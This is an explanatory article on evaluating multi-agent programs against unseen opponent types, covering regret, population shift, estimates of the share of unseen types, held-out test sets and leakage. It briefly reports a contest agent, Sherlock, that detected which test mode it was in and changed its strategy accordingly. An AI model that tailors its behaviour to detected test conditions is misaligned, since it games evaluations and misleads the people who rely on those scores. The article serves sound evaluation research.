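# Hidden opponent types: measuring and reducing the gap between known and unknown opponents

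## Opponent types, populations and the gap between them

Many computer programs now deal with agents that somebody else controls. A bidding program faces other bidders, and a self-driving car shares the road with human drivers and cars running another company's software. Developers train and test such a program against the counterparts available to them, such as recorded customers, hand-written scripts or copies of the program itself. In use, it meets counterparts whose goals and habits the developers have not seen. Its results depend on how the new counterparts differ from the earlier ones, and on whether the difference changes what the program should do.

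Researchers tend to call the other agent an "opponent" even when it is a teammate or a customer. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) trace the habit to early work on chess and other competitive games. The broad sense is more useful because a partner who misreads a signal can hurt an agent's results as much as a rival who sets a trap.

### From private information to behaviour

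The notion of a type comes from the economist John Harsanyi. His *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) considers two firms that compete on price without precise information about each other's costs or finances. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, on what it thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, on what it thinks firm 2 thinks about firm 1's beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of games with incomplete information.

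His solution was to imagine that, before play begins, chance draws each player from a hypothetical population of individuals of different "types". A type specifies everything private and relevant about the player. For the two firms, that means production costs, financial resources and how much the firm knows about its rival. Each firm knows its own type but not the other's, and both know the probability of every combination of types, so a single probability distribution replaces the endless chain of beliefs. This is much like a card game after the deal, where each player sees only one hand but everyone knows the deck, and game theorists already had methods for analyzing such games.

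However, everybody has to know that distribution. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) reports, from a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, that this was the assumption people disputed at the time. A theorist can treat it as a modelling device, but somebody who builds a negotiating program on it is making a factual claim about the program's future customers, and has usually met only some of them.

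Harsanyi's types describe players' private circumstances, and the players still reason from those circumstances to actions. Economists later added types with the behaviour built in. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) describes the reputation models that Fudenberg and Levine published in 1989 and 1992, in which some players are "commitment types" whose behaviour the modeller fixes. Bargaining theory has the obstinate type, who always demands the same price. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) describes this as a standard assumption. Anyone who keeps repeating one demand can build a reputation for being obstinate, so a buyer facing a stubborn seller cannot tell at once whether the seller is really an obstinate type.

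In artificial intelligence, Albrecht and colleagues define a type as a "blackbox" programme that takes in the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each available action. The programme may have any structure, and it may learn and change during play. The researchers consider this definition faithful to Harsanyi, whose types set the parameters of a player's strategy as well as of its payoffs. According to Albrecht and Stone, an expert can write such types by hand, an agent can learn them from earlier encounters or old records, or software can generate them from a description of the task. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, use the word more narrowly, for predefined models of opponents that react only to the current state of the game. They call this "a strong assumption", since such opponents never learn.

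The behavioural reading of "type" gives developers something they can run and test against. However, they can't list every possible type, because probabilities vary continuously and the types are therefore uncountable. The older and newer readings are compatible if "type" means the hidden characteristics (goals, information, habits) that determine how an agent behaves, and "policy" means the behaviour itself.

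### Policies, best responses and regret

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, for every situation, where the situation includes what the agent remembers of the encounter so far. The other definitions can be illustrated with an invented example in which a program negotiates purchases for its owner and meets three types of counterparty, each with its own policy. A cooperator deals openly and shares the gains. A haggler fights over every concession but keeps the agreement. An exploiter takes advantage of any trust and gives nothing back.

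The program can be Trusting, which means that it discloses its position and relies on promises. It can be Testing, in which case it starts with small commitments and extends larger ones to counterparties who honour them. Or it can be Guarded and accept only deals that require no trust at all. The owner's payoffs are these:

| Policy | Cooperator | Haggler | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 10 | 4 | −10 |
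| Testing | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Guarded | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The best response to an opponent, or to a mix of opponents, is the policy that scores highest against it. Trusting is the best response to the cooperator, Testing to the haggler, and Guarded to the exploiter. An owner who knew the counterparty's type in advance would choose the highest-scoring policy in that type's column.

Regret measures the cost of not knowing. Write $U(\pi,\theta)$ for the average payoff of policy $\pi$ against type $\theta$. The regret of $\pi$ against $\theta$ is

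$$R(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',\theta)-U(\pi,\theta),$$

the payoff of the best response minus the payoff of the policy in question. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, define it this way for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Against an exploiter, Trusting has a regret of 13 and Testing a regret of 1. Guarded has none there, but a regret of 7 against a cooperator, which is the price of refusing a good partner.

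When the mix of types is fixed, the policy with the highest average score also has the lowest average regret, because the best-response payoffs do not depend on the policy being judged. *ROTATE* (2025), a method for training agents to work with unknown teammates, relies partly on a proof of this. With 70% cooperators and 30% hagglers, an owner who always knew the type would average 8.8. Trusting averages 8.2 and Testing 7.4, so their regrets are 0.6 and 1.4, and Trusting is ahead by 0.8 on either measure. Average score and regret can recommend different policies only when the mix is uncertain.

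Exploitability measures how a policy does against its worst opponent instead of a given one. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) defines it for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as the amount that an adversary playing a best response wins beyond the game's value. That value is what the adversary would get if both sides played an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone). In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper and has an exploitability of 1 per round, while a player who picks at random has an exploitability of 0. The random player also wins nothing, on average, from the one who always chooses rock. The definition does not carry over to bargaining, because both sides can gain from a deal and there is no single value to measure from.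 Even where the definition applies, calculating exploitability requires a best response to the policy, which can be hard to compute, according to the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

### Observed and hidden populations

The observed population consists of the opponents available for training and development, with the share of each type among them. The hidden population consists of the opponents the agent will meet in use, whose types and shares nobody knows beforehand. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of simulated social situations for testing groups of agents, uses this split. The agents under test, the "focal population", learn in the physical environment of the game. They are then tested there with a "background population" whose members they have never encountered. Villin and colleagues do the same and freeze the policy before the test, so that it cannot learn from the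 unfamiliar agents.

Developers who want a single score have to weight the types somehow. The nominal type distribution is the set of shares that they assume, and they usually estimate it from the observed population. If $p(\theta)$ is the share of type $\theta$, the score of a policy is

$$U(\pi,p)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,U(\pi,\theta).$$

Suppose that the negotiating program's developers have seen 70% cooperators, 30% hagglers and no exploiters. Trusting earns $0.7\times10+0.3\times4=8.2$, Testing earns 7.4 and Guarded earns 3, so they release Trusting. But the counterparties it meets in use are 50% cooperators, 25% hagglers and 25% exploiters. Trusting now earns 3.5 and Testing earns 6.0. The program's code is the same, but it earns less than half of the 8.2 its developers calculated.

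A quarter is a large share of exploiters, and the ranking flips long before that. Hold hagglers at 30% and let exploiters replace cooperators until they make up a share $x$ of the population. Trusting earns

$$10(0.7-x)+4(0.3)-10x=8.2-20x,$$

and Testing earns

$$8(0.7-x)+6(0.3)+2x=7.4-6x.$$

The two are equal when $14x=0.8$, so Trusting stops being the best response once exploiters exceed about 5.7% of the population. The threshold is this low because replacing a cooperator with an exploiter turns Trusting's gain of 10 into a loss of 10, but lowers Testing's payoff by only 6. It rises to 8% if exploiters replace hagglers instead, and to about 6.3% if they replace both types in proportion. Guarded overtakes Testing only when exploiters make up at least three-quarters of the population.

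So the size of a change in the population is a poor guide to its importance. A rise from no exploiters to 5% leaves Trusting the right choice, but a further rise to 6% makes it the wrong one. An experiment in *Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) separates the size of a change from its effect on the best response. Opponents in twelve small games, each with three actions per player, began by choosing their actions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, then switched to new probabilities at step 100. The largest switch, to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, changed the best response in 26 of 36 combinations of game and action labelling. In the other ten, an agent that missed the switch would still have chosen the right action.

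### Three ways the populations can differ

In the simplest case, the hidden population contains the same types as the observed one but in different proportions. The payoff table is then complete, and only the weights $p(\theta)$ are wrong. Better estimates of the proportions help, as does a training objective that does not rely entirely on one estimate. Villin and colleagues point out that the common practice of training on a uniform mix of partners "only optimises performance for that specific distribution". They instead train against the worst mix of the available partners, which sets a lower bound on the score for every other mix of those partners.

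That floor does not hold against types outside the set. If nobody on the development team has thought of exploiters, the table has only two columns, cooperators and hagglers. No mix of those two brings Trusting below 4, so a developer who checks every mix will report a worst case of 4, and the program will then lose 10 each time it meets an exploiter. Reweighting the known types cannot fix this, because the exploiter column is missing from the table. Developers can widen the set of opponents in training and search for types that break the agent. They can also have the agent detect during play that its opponent resembles none of the known types and switch to a cautious fallback policy.

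The move from 0% to 25% exploiters can be either kind of difference, depending on what the developers knew. If they had read complaints about exploiters and worked out the third column, they had misjudged a proportion. If they had never thought of exploiters, they faced an unseen type. The owner loses the same money either way, but sampling the familiar types more carefully would not have helped in the second case.

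The remaining difference is that releasing the agent can change which types it meets. Adaptation within an encounter poses no special difficulty, because a type in the sense of Albrecht and colleagues has a programme that can respond to the history. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) use the term endogenous non-stationarity for what happens when other agents respond to the deployed policy and their responses alter the conditions under which it operates. One of their examples is software that screens job applications, which leads candidates to rewrite their CVs and recruiters to shift their criteria. This is a position paper, and its claim that more aggressive optimisation provokes faster adaptation rests more on an argument about incentives than on measurement. Performative reinforcement learning treats the mechanism formally,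 and *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a framework in which the rewards and the behaviour of the environment are functions of the policy in use.

In the bargaining example, the shares $p(\theta)$ would then depend on the row of the table. Suppose counterparties learn which policy the program uses, and exploiters make up 10% of them where it is Trusting and 2% where it is Testing, in each case replacing cooperators. Developers who respond by measuring the population again and choosing the best response to it will keep switching between the two policies. While Testing is in use, they count 2% exploiters, which is below the threshold, and switch to Trusting. Exploiters then rise to 10%, above the threshold, and the developers switch back. They need to compare how each policy does against the population it produces. Trusting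 gets 6.2 and Testing about 7.3. No record of past opponents contains those numbers, so the remedy has to include test opponents who respond to the agent and a limit on how much any of them can extract from it.

### What a high observed score depends on

Trusting's score of 8.2 is a sum of three terms, and the term for exploiters is zero because their observed share is zero. If the payoff against exploiters were −1,000 instead of −10, the score would still be 8.2. The score also gives no information about how the shares will change. A developer could be misled even by a sample from the right population. If 5.7% of counterparties are exploiters, a sample of twenty contains none of them about 31% of the time. Opponents who met the program before its release also had no reason to adjust to it.

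Self-play, or training an agent against copies of itself, makes high scores especially easy to get because the copies learn together and adapt to one another's habits. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes how this problem was discovered in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and give one another hints about them. Policies that scored well together failed with partners from separate training runs, because each group had settled on private conventions about what a hint meant. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), agents can fail to cooperate even with others that the same algorithm produced from a different random seed, the number that sets the chance events of a training run.

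## Choosing opponents to test against

The developers of the bargaining program cannot test it on counterparties they have never met, but they can estimate how much of the population their records have missed and build stand-ins for the missing part. The records help with the estimate but hardly at all with the stand-ins, because they don't describe the types that never turned up.

### Estimating the share of unseen types

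Suppose the developers have sorted their notes on 100 past counterparties by behaviour. They count 62 cooperators, 30 hagglers and 8 who each behaved in a way that nobody else did. For example, one reopened the price after signing, and another sent a different negotiator to every meeting. How likely is counterparty 101 to belong to a type that is not in the notes?

The Good-Turing estimate is the share of the sample whose type appears exactly once, which here is 8%. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked it out while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, write it as $\Phi_1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size and $\Phi_1$ is the number of types that appear exactly once.

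To see why it works, take one counterparty out of the notes and check whether the other 99 include anyone of the same type. They don't if that counterparty's type occurs only once. Repeating this for all 100 produces 8 surprises in 100 tries, and each try is a rehearsal of meeting somebody new. The rehearsals use 99 earlier encounters where the real question has 100, and this mismatch is the only source of bias. In symbols, a type with share $p(\theta)$ stays out of $n$ independent draws with probability $(1-p(\theta))^n$, so the expected unseen share is

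$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,(1-p(\theta))^{n},$$

while the expected value of the estimate is the same sum with $n-1$ in the exponent. The two differ by at most $1/n$, or one percentage point in this case.

Chance adds a larger error. Rajaraman and colleagues derive an approximate formula for it from the number of types that occur once and the number that occur twice. With the counts above, the typical error is about 2.7 percentage points. For the least favourable population, it would be about 8 points at the same sample size.

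Even with an estimate of 8%, the developers don't know how much the new types would reduce performance, which is the number they most need. The estimate can also have a large relative error when the unseen share is very small. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator of the unseen share is consistent for every population without assumptions about the distribution.

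The result also depends on how finely the developers sort counterparties into types. If every difference in tone counts as a new type, all 100 counterparties are unique and the estimate is 100%. If "haggler" covers everyone who ever objected to a price, the estimate may be 0%. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) covers cases like this, where individuals differ by degree. The developers choose a measure of distance between behaviours and a radius $r$, and the estimate becomes the share of sampled individuals who lie farther than $r$ from all the others. The guarantee is weaker, with a root-mean-square error of at most $\sqrt{7/n}$, or 26 percentage points for 100 counterparties. The developers must also justify their choice of distance. For testing, a sensible choice would treat two opponents as close when the same policy is best against both.

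### A clean run of 51

Sometimes developers have a particular type in mind. If they have read complaints about exploiters, they need to estimate how common exploiters are rather than the total share of all unseen types. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) distinguishes these two problems and treats the probability of each unobserved outcome separately.

In the simplest case the calculation is short. If exploiters make up a share $x$ of the population, a sample of $n$ independent counterparties contains none of them with probability $(1-x)^n$. Trusting stops being the best policy when $x$ reaches $0.8/14$, or about 5.7%. Setting

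$$(1-0.8/14)^n \le 0.05$$

gives $n\ge 50.9$. After 51 independent encounters without an exploiter, the developers can therefore be 95% confident that exploiters are below the threshold. This means that if the share were 5.7% or higher, a clean run of 51 would happen less than one time in twenty. For 99% confidence they would need 79. If one exploiter turned up, they would need 82 encounters in all to have 95% confidence again. A handy approximation for a clean run at the 95% level is $3/n$.

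The required sample is much larger when exploiters do more damage. If Trusting lost 1,000 instead of 10 to an exploiter, Testing would do better than Trusting once exploiters exceeded 0.08% of the population, and the developers would need about 3,760 encounters without an exploiter. Few firms could collect that many before release, so most cannot expect to rule out rare and very damaging opponents by sampling alone.

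Naming the type in advance also gives a tighter limit on how common it could be. Maurer proves a limit on the total share of unseen types that depends on the order in which individuals arrive. If none of the last $m$ individuals was of a new type when it arrived, that share is below roughly $8.6/m$ with 95% confidence. After 100 encounters with no new type, the limit is about 8.6% for all unseen types together, compared with 3% for one type that the developers had specified beforehand.

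All of this assumes that the counterparties are independent draws from the population that the program will meet, but a firm's records are rarely such a sample. Suppose that the firm keeps notes only on completed deals, and that exploiters are one-twentieth as likely as others to complete one. If a quarter of all counterparties are exploiters, they make up only 1.6% of the notes, and 51 entries will contain none of them 43% of the time. If the sales staff turn every exploiter away at the start, the notes will contain none, however many entries they have. Good-Turing fails for the same reason, since it estimates the chance that the next *recorded* counterparty will be new.

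Repeat customers cause a milder version of the problem. Fifty-one conversations with ten firms are closer to ten independent draws than to 51, and ten draws have a better than even chance of missing a type that makes up 5.7% of opponents.

Developers can sometimes undo the selection by asking sales staff whom they turned away and by following up on abandoned deals. Otherwise, they have to create the missing opponents, because more records of the same kind won't help. Held-out opponents are those that developers keep out of training and development to represent the hidden population in a test. Researchers have built sets of held-out opponents in several ways, three of which show most of the problems involved.

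### Melting Pot: one environment, different inhabitants

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) explains the design of the original Melting Pot suite with the example of self-driving cars. Their maker does not know whether they will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. As in *Melting Pot 2.0*, the agents under test meet an unfamiliar background population in a familiar environment, called the substrate. A substrate and a background population together form a scenario. The 2021 suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, for two to sixteen players.

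In resident mode, the agents under test outnumber the background players, and the scenario tests whether the agents' way of dealing with one another holds up when a few unfamiliar players join. In visitor mode, the background players are the majority, and the agents under test have to learn their conventions. The bargaining program would be a visitor in a market of human traders and a resident in one where most traders had bought the same program. Another mode uses copies of a single policy for every player, to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

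To make a background player, the designers decide how it should behave and reward an agent for events that go with that behaviour. If no single reward produces it, they train several simple behaviours and link them with a short script. For Clean Up, a game in which berries stop growing unless somebody cleans a river, they built a player that cleans only while others are cleaning. The designers watch each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and reject those that do not behave as intended. Making players this way is much less work than inventing a new game for every test, but the set contains only behaviours that a designer thought of.

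Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in an ordinary version and a "prosocial" version that shared rewards among the players during training. In Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the prosocial versions of two algorithms scored about as well in training as the ordinary ones, but close to random against the background players. They had learned only to cooperate, because everyone they met in training cooperated, and defectors took advantage of them. Trusting fails against exploiters for the same reason. In Clean Up, however, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random play, so training agents to be selfish isn't a general remedy.

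These algorithms date from 2016 to 2020, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The scale was also imperfect. Leibo and colleagues estimated the highest possible score by training an extra agent directly on each test scenario. In some games the background players were too strong for this agent to learn against, and it did worse than agents that had never seen the scenario, so the top of the scale was not always the best response. Later researchers kept the separation of the environment from its population.

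### The Concordia contest

A contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 carried the idea over to agents built on language models. Concordia is a text-based simulation in which players describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a "game master", also a language model, decides what happens. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report that 197 people took part and made 878 submission attempts, and that 25 teams entered a final agent. There were five substrates:

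- merchants haggling over fruit
- friends choosing a pub
- workers deciding whether to strike
- villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- a reality show made up of small games such as the prisoner's dilemma

The organisers said contestants worked behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Contestants knew the scoring principle, but not the situations or other players their agents would face. For two months they could submit an agent once every 24 hours and see how it scored on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final agents in 14 held-out scenarios, in resident and visitor modes, with background players they had also withheld. Some of these players were uncooperative, to test whether an agent could look after itself. Every team used the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not buy an advantage. Teams wrote only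 the code around the model, such as memory, calculations and instructions.

On a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario, the average agent scored 0.426. Scores varied widely, and in one scenario the average was close to 0.9. Only five agents did reliably better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent", and most of the rest were indistinguishable from it or worse. Each demand for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered a scenario's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

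Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in the development phase. Smith and colleagues suggest the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios, which is plausible, but they give no figures for the drop.

The held-out scenarios changed the time, the place and the number of players as well as the co-players, so unfamiliar co-players may account for only part of the drop.

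The contest shows more clearly how much a ranking can depend on the opponents. After the held-out scenarios, the five leading agents and the baseline played one another. The agent that had led on Elo ratings (the system used in chess) came last, below the baseline, and the agent that had been fourth won. Three other ranking methods put the former leader fourth rather than last, so the size of its fall depends on the method.

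The contest used only one small model from 2024. Smith and colleagues report that it sometimes produced irrelevant output, and participants complained that an agent's actions did not match what it had just said. The 0.426 therefore doesn't show how well agents built on the models of late 2026 would cooperate with strangers.

### Partners that call for different responses

Once software can generate dozens of test opponents, the tester has to choose among them. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule for choosing them when testing zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with unfamiliar partners without further training. It mainly uses Overcooked, a game in which cooks share a kitchen and prepare and deliver dishes together.

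They generate candidates by giving each partner its own tastes. A partner receives the reward

$$r_w = r + \phi\cdot w,$$

where $r$ is the game's ordinary reward, $\phi$ records which events have just happened (an onion going into a pot, say), and $w$ is a list of weights that makes the partner like some events and dislike others. Because $r$ stays in the formula, the partner still has a reason to get the meal cooked. Limits on the size and number of the weights exclude very strange habits. A second agent trains alongside each partner for the ordinary reward alone, and it becomes an approximate best response to that partner.

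To choose from these candidates, Wang and colleagues compare the best responses to the partners and ignore how the partners behave. Picking the partners that behave most differently from one another can fail because they may still call for the same response. For example, one haggler may shout and another may send long, polite letters, but Testing is the best policy against both. A set with ten such hagglers tests one skill ten times, so an agent with that skill gets a misleadingly high average. Partners that behave alike can also call for opposite policies, as when an exploiter is as friendly as a cooperator until it breaks its promise.

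For each candidate $i$, they count how often each event occurs in the play of its best response, which gives a vector $\theta_i$. They then build a matrix of similarities, $K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$, and look for the subset of candidates whose part of the matrix has the largest determinant. For two candidates the determinant is

$$|\theta_1|^2\,|\theta_2|^2-(\theta_1\cdot\theta_2)^2.$$

The score is zero when the two best responses do the same things in the same proportions. For count vectors of a given length, it is largest when the best responses have no events in common. If three best responses have the counts (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first two score 0 as a pair, and either pair that includes the third scores 1.

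*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) still uses this rule, picking 12 test partners from 24 candidates in one game and from 60 in another. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 12 from 60, too many to check one by one, so Wang and colleagues draw subsets at random, with a method that favours large determinants, and keep the best. They also add versions of the chosen partners from earlier in training, when they scored about half as much, so that the set includes both clumsy and skilled partners.

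Wang and colleagues show that their rule yields more varied best responses than choosing partners by their own behaviour. This is almost guaranteed, because the rule maximises that variety. Their comparison with people is more informative. They ranked five training methods by how well the resulting agents played with human partners in two kitchen layouts, then checked which kinds of artificial partner reproduced that ranking, using a correlation in which 1 means identical order.

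| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Imitations of human players | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With only five methods to rank, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90, so the differences in the first layout are small. The comparison covers the whole procedure, so it does not separate the benefit of the selection rule from that of the varied candidates.

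*CooT* (2025) reports that the relative performance of the methods stayed stable when the evaluation was repeated with two sets of partners drawn at random instead of by the diversity rule. A good pool of candidates may therefore be enough for deciding which of several methods is better. Selection should matter more when the pool is lopsided. If it held ninety hagglers and one exploiter, for example, a random dozen would probably leave the exploiter out.

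No selection rule can help if the task is too easy. In two of the older Overcooked layouts, even agents trained by plain self-play did well with the test partners, so those layouts did not separate good methods from bad ones. Wang and colleagues got larger differences between methods both from kitchens that required more interaction between the cooks and from adding recipes. They acknowledge that someone has to write the list of events by hand and that it may not cover everything partners do in real use.

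### Who makes the opponents

A team that trains an agent is badly placed to write its test opponents, because it will tend to leave the same things out of both. Using the same algorithm for the training partners and the test partners has a similar effect. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that, in Overcooked, most earlier methods did substantially worse with partners produced by other training methods than with separately trained partners from their own method. In preliminary results from *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), two well-known population-based methods also did worse when the procedure for generating partners changed. Both papers report that their own new method held up well, as one would expect from papers that introduce a method, but the results for the older methods don't depend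 on that.

Language models raise the same issue. In *The Collaboration Gap*, by Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), two agents each saw about half the cells of a maze and had to agree on every move. The researchers tested 32 models alone and with copies of themselves, and paired some of them with each other. Many models that solved mazes well alone did much worse with a copy. In mixed pairs, the result depended on the partner's model family and on which agent spoke first. A test set with only one model, always in the same role, would miss both effects.

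Failures against hand-written opponents are easy to interpret. *PopGen* (2026), which presents a method for generating varied training partners, tests agents with four hand-written, held-out partners in each environment. In a hunting game, one of them chases only stags, which it cannot catch without help, and another chases only rabbits. An agent that does badly with the stag hunter has evidently not learned to join in. Wang and colleagues rate such rule-based partners as diverse and realistic but laborious to write and hard to extend to new settings. They consider human players the most faithful to real use, but expensive, and tests with them cannot be repeated exactly. Imitations of human players cost less, but they are useful only to the extent that they behave like people.

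The best people to write an exploiter for testing the bargaining program are probably those outside the development team who have dealt with one, such as fraud investigators or the sales staff who turned exploiters away. A set of opponents built this way is not a random sample of the hidden population, so the program's average score against it does not predict what the program will earn in use. The developers should look at the score against each type separately and apply their own range of assumptions about each type's share of the population.

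### Leaks and reuse

The Melting Pot protocol forbids training in the test scenarios, but the project is open source, so preventing leaks depends on researchers following the rule. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, enforce secrecy technically by keeping their test partners on their own server. These partners are programs for the card game Hanabi that they trained on about 148,000 games between people and then refined by self-play. They publish only 3,079 of the games. A team must register its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games.

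Their results also give an idea of how much a leak could raise scores. One baseline method imitates human players, then trains an agent to play well with the imitation. Trained on the public games, it averaged 19.41 points out of 25 with two players and 11.89 with three. When Dizdarević and colleagues gave it all the games, including those used to build the test partners, it averaged 22.59 and 18.80. Part of the gain comes from having more data, so the increase is a rough upper limit on the effect of a leak.

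Test opponents can leak into training even if nobody copies them. If the same generator produces both the training and test partners, an agent may have trained with near-duplicates of its test partners. *CooT* checked for this by comparing the actions its training and test partners would choose in 10,000 random game states. The training partners differed from the test partners slightly more than a random policy did.

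The format of a test can also give information to the agents being tested. Sherlock, a Concordia entry, changed its strategy depending on whether it found copies of itself among the other players, which in effect told it whether it was in resident or visitor mode. It finished well down the rankings, but testers can't count on every agent that does this performing badly. Varying the proportions of familiar and unfamiliar players would make this trick less useful.

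Reusing a test set weakens it even if no opponent leaks, because developers keep the changes that raised the score, and some raised it only by luck. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. They kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest. The combination scored over 63% on the held-out examples. Developers do much the same when they try hundreds of small changes to an agent and keep those that help against the held-out opponents.

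Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the developer learns from each test. If the held-out score is close to the training score, the developer learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, the developer receives the held-out score with random noise added. The number of tests that a held-out set can support then grows exponentially with its size, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size.

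Sets of opponents are usually too small for such guarantees. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for the number of independent test cases needed. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an agent and wants all 20 scores to be within 0.1 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 95% confidence. If the developer fixes all 20 versions in advance, about 335 cases are enough. If each version depends on how the previous one scored, the simple safe method is to draw a new set each time, which takes about 6,700 cases in total. Each opponent counts as one case, however many games the agent plays against it. The 1,000 games that Dizdarević and colleagues allow are against two partner programs, so they provide only two cases, even if they measure the score against those two precisely.

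With a dozen or so opponents, the practical approach is to keep two sets. Developers can test against the first set as often as they like, treating it as part of the observed population from then on. They hold back the second set until the agent is finished, test against it once, and write new opponents before the next release.

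## Measuring the gap between known and unknown opponents

Testing a policy against held-out opponents produces one score per opponent. Developers can summarise these scores as a single number in several ways, and the choice can change which policy ranks highest.

### Averages, regret and the worst opponent

The most direct measure is the seen-unseen gap, which is the average score against training opponents minus the average score against held-out ones:

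$$G(\pi)=\bar U_S(\pi)-\bar U_H(\pi).$$

Here $S$ is the set of training opponents, $H$ is the held-out set, and the bar means an average over the set. Suppose the developers of the bargaining program trained it on 70% cooperators and 30% hagglers, and a fraud investigator then wrote an exploiter for them to hold out. Trusting has a gap of 8.2 − (−10) = 18.2, and Testing has a gap of 7.4 − 2 = 5.4. Guarded has a gap of zero because it earns the same low payoff of 3 against every opponent.

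The gap can also be large when the policy is not at fault. Exploiters are poor counterparties for anyone. Even the best response earns only 3 from them, compared with an average of 8.8 from the training mix. Regret removes this effect. Each score equals the best response's score minus the policy's regret, so the gap splits into two parts:

$$G(\pi)=(\bar B_S-\bar B_H)+(\bar R_H(\pi)-\bar R_S(\pi)),$$

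where $\bar B$ is the average score of the best responses and $\bar R$ is the policy's average regret. The first bracket is 5.8 for all three policies. Testing's regret falls from 1.4 against the training mix to 1 against the exploiter, so its gap comes entirely from the change of opponents. Trusting's regret rises from 0.6 to 13.

The weakness of regret is that it requires the best response to every test opponent. That response is easy to look up in a table with three rows, but in a complex game developers have to train an agent to approximate it. If the training goes badly, as it did in some Melting Pot scenarios, the measured regret is too low or even negative.

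An average across opponents can hide the result against the one that matters most. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning on a hide-and-seek game, then tested it against nine simple programs and GPT-5.4, with 20 matches per opponent.

In *Beyond Successful Play*, the model's average payoff as the hider rose from 2.0 to 2.4 points per match between updates 100 and 600 of training. Its payoff rose from 25.1 to 33.4 against an easy program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, but fell from −7.3 to −17.5 against GPT-5.4. Without the easy program, the average at update 600 would be −1.0.

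Developers who worry about such cases can look at the worst opponent's score,

$$W(\pi)=\min_{\theta\in H}U(\pi,\theta).$$

With all three types in the test set, Guarded has a worst score of 3, Testing 2 and Trusting −10. A developer who looked only at the worst score would choose Guarded, which earns 1 point more than Testing from each exploiter and 5 points less from each cooperator. The worst score also depends on which opponents are in the set. Adding one can lower it but never raise it, so worst scores from test sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

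Luck pushes the worst score down too. Suppose an agent's true win rate is 60% against each of ten opponents, and it plays each of them 20 times. The lowest of the ten measured win rates will be about 43% on average, even though the opponents are equally hard. An evaluator can avoid this by using the first batch of games only to find the apparent worst opponent, then playing a fresh batch against it and reporting the score from that batch.

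Scores can also be too high because the opponents malfunction. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a contest for language-model agents that drew 944 submissions from 76 teams. In the final stage, 39% of games of Codenames, a word-association game, ended because of an illegal clue. Half the games of Secret Mafia, a game of deception, had at least one error. The organisers concluded that Secret Mafia rankings could reflect surviving other agents' failures as much as strategic ability. A held-out set full of opponents that forfeit would make almost any policy look robust, so developers should report results from error-free games separately.

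### Agents that trained apart

A team with no held-out opponents can still get a first measurement from its own training runs. It trains the same algorithm several times, changing only the random seed, and pairs agents from different runs. The scores go in a square table called a cross-play matrix. The diagonal holds the scores of agents that trained together, and the other cells hold the scores of agents from different runs.

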